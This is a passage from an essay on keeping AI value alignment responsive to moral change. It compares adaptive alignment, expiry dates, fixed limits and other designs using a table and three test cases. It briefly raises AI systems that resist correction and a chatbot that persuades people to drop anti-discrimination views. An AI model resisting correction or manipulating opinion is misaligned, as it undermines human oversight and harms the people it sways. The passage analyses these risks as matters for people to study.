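$$\alpha = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \eta d^2}\,\alpha_{\text{target}}.$$

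For example, if the normal pull is 0.8, it drops to 0.2 when $\eta d^2$ is three times $\rho$. It rises again once the user has caught up.

Weakening the pull isn't enough by itself. In one simulation, the assistant's record stayed near the user's old values during a sudden change, and drew the user back toward them when the pull recovered. Tomašev and colleagues therefore also make the record update faster when $d$ is large, though they warn that this could make the system swing back and forth.

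The more serious difficulty is that nobody can measure $d$, because nobody has a list of the values that suit current conditions. A real assistant would need a substitute, and the easiest one to measure is public opinion. An assistant that relied on it would follow harmful shifts as well as helpful ones. Tomašev and colleagues want future systems to be able to reason, which might help an assistant assess why people were changing their minds. But the assistant would need its own moral standards to do this, and someone would have to choose them.

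### Fixing a few limits

If we can't tell which future changes will be improvements, we could try to keep as many options open as possible. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) writes that we have almost no idea what the best possible future looks like, so committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can find its own way to a very good future. In viatopia, existential risk would probably be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain possible, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection.

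Some of these conditions would need firm protection. A society can't go on reflecting if one group has silenced the others, or if its AI systems resist correction. Anthropic already asks Claude to give highest priority to one such limit, not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it. The best limits probably also protect people's ability to change everything else.

Today's generation would still be choosing the fixed limits, and it may choose badly. The US Constitution, for example, barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and no amendment could bring that date forward. But the limit had an end date, and Congress banned the trade as soon as it could. MacAskill lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. Such commitments would combine fixed limits with Jefferson's expiry dates.

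Limits can also expand. MacAskill warns in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that the world might start by agreeing on a few minimal moral norms and end up locking in far more.

For now, companies choose most of the limits on their own models. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can help shape, but it still writes the Model Spec. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic doesn't say who is in charge of changing its constitution or who must approve a change. He also thinks it is far too early to make the document hard to amend. Keeping a new document easy to amend is sensible, but limits that a company can easily change offer people little protection from that company.

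A company's published limits may not cover every use of its models, either. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* recounts that the US Defense Department demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes in February 2026. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's constitution played no role in the dispute because it doesn't govern military uses, so the relevant limits were in a contract.

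### Three test cases

We can compare these designs by applying them to three changes, one real and two invented. The fast change among adults is the real rise in American acceptance of same-sex relations from 2002 to 2018, which came mostly from people changing their minds. In the slow change between cohorts, nobody changes their mind, and replacement raises support for some practice by 0.3 points a year. In the reversal, a popular chatbot argues against laws that protect a minority from discrimination, and support for those laws falls by 10 points.

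The table shows whether each design would admit, delay or block the change. For comparison, the last row covers a widely used model that its developers never update.

| Design | Fast change among adults | Slow change between cohorts | Reversal caused by an AI persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on influence | Admits | Admits | Blocks only if the persuader must follow the rules and would break them |
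| Expiry dates | Delays until renewal | Admits with a small delay | Delays, then admits if it has lasted |
| Following change | Admits | Admits | Admits, and may speed it up |
| A few fixed limits | Admits unless it crosses a limit | Admits unless it crosses a limit | Blocks only if it crosses a limit |
| No updates | Delays | Delays, or blocks if the model also forms the newcomers' views | Delays |

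The length of the term matters much more for the fast change. If a model's principles had reflected public opinion in 2002 and lasted for 19 years, the model would have been 26.6 points behind by 2018. For the slow change, it would be less than 6 points behind when the principles lapsed. With a four-year term, the largest gap would be about 7 points for the fast change and 1 point for the slow one.

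However, some delay helps against the persuader. In the British experiments, only about a seventh of the effect of AI persuasion remained after five to ten months. Most of the 10-point fall would probably be gone by the next renewal if the chatbot stopped arguing, but if it kept arguing, the fall would remain and the new principles would reflect it.

Adaptive alignment does worst when conditions haven't changed but the persuader has drawn a user away from values that suited them. The equations depend on the size of the gap between the user's earlier and current values, not its cause, so the assistant weakens its pull toward the earlier values and quickly learns the new ones. If the user learns from current conditions at a rate of 0.05 and the assistant pulls with a strength of 0.1, together they close about 15 percent of the gap in the first step, compared with 5 percent if the assistant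 stops pulling.

Fixed limits would stop the reversal only if they included protection from discrimination. That limit would then also hinder people who later found good reasons to change those laws.

No single design allows both ordinary changes and also reliably stops the reversal, but combining designs might do better. Developers could renew a model's principles every few years, limit how it may influence people, and check whether opinion was moving differently among people who rarely use AI. Suppose support for the laws fell by 10 points among regular users and by 3 points among similar people who seldom used AI. The model could follow only the 3-point fall until the next renewal, when developers would check how much of the other 7-point fall remained. If the chatbot had stopped arguing and the effect faded as it did in Britain, about 1 of those 7 points would be left within a year.

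This would work only while enough people rarely used AI and didn't pick up their opinions from friends who used it often. It would also hold back good changes that AI had helped bring about. If a chatbot talked millions of people out of a prejudice by telling them the truth, the model would treat their new view as equally suspect until the next renewal.
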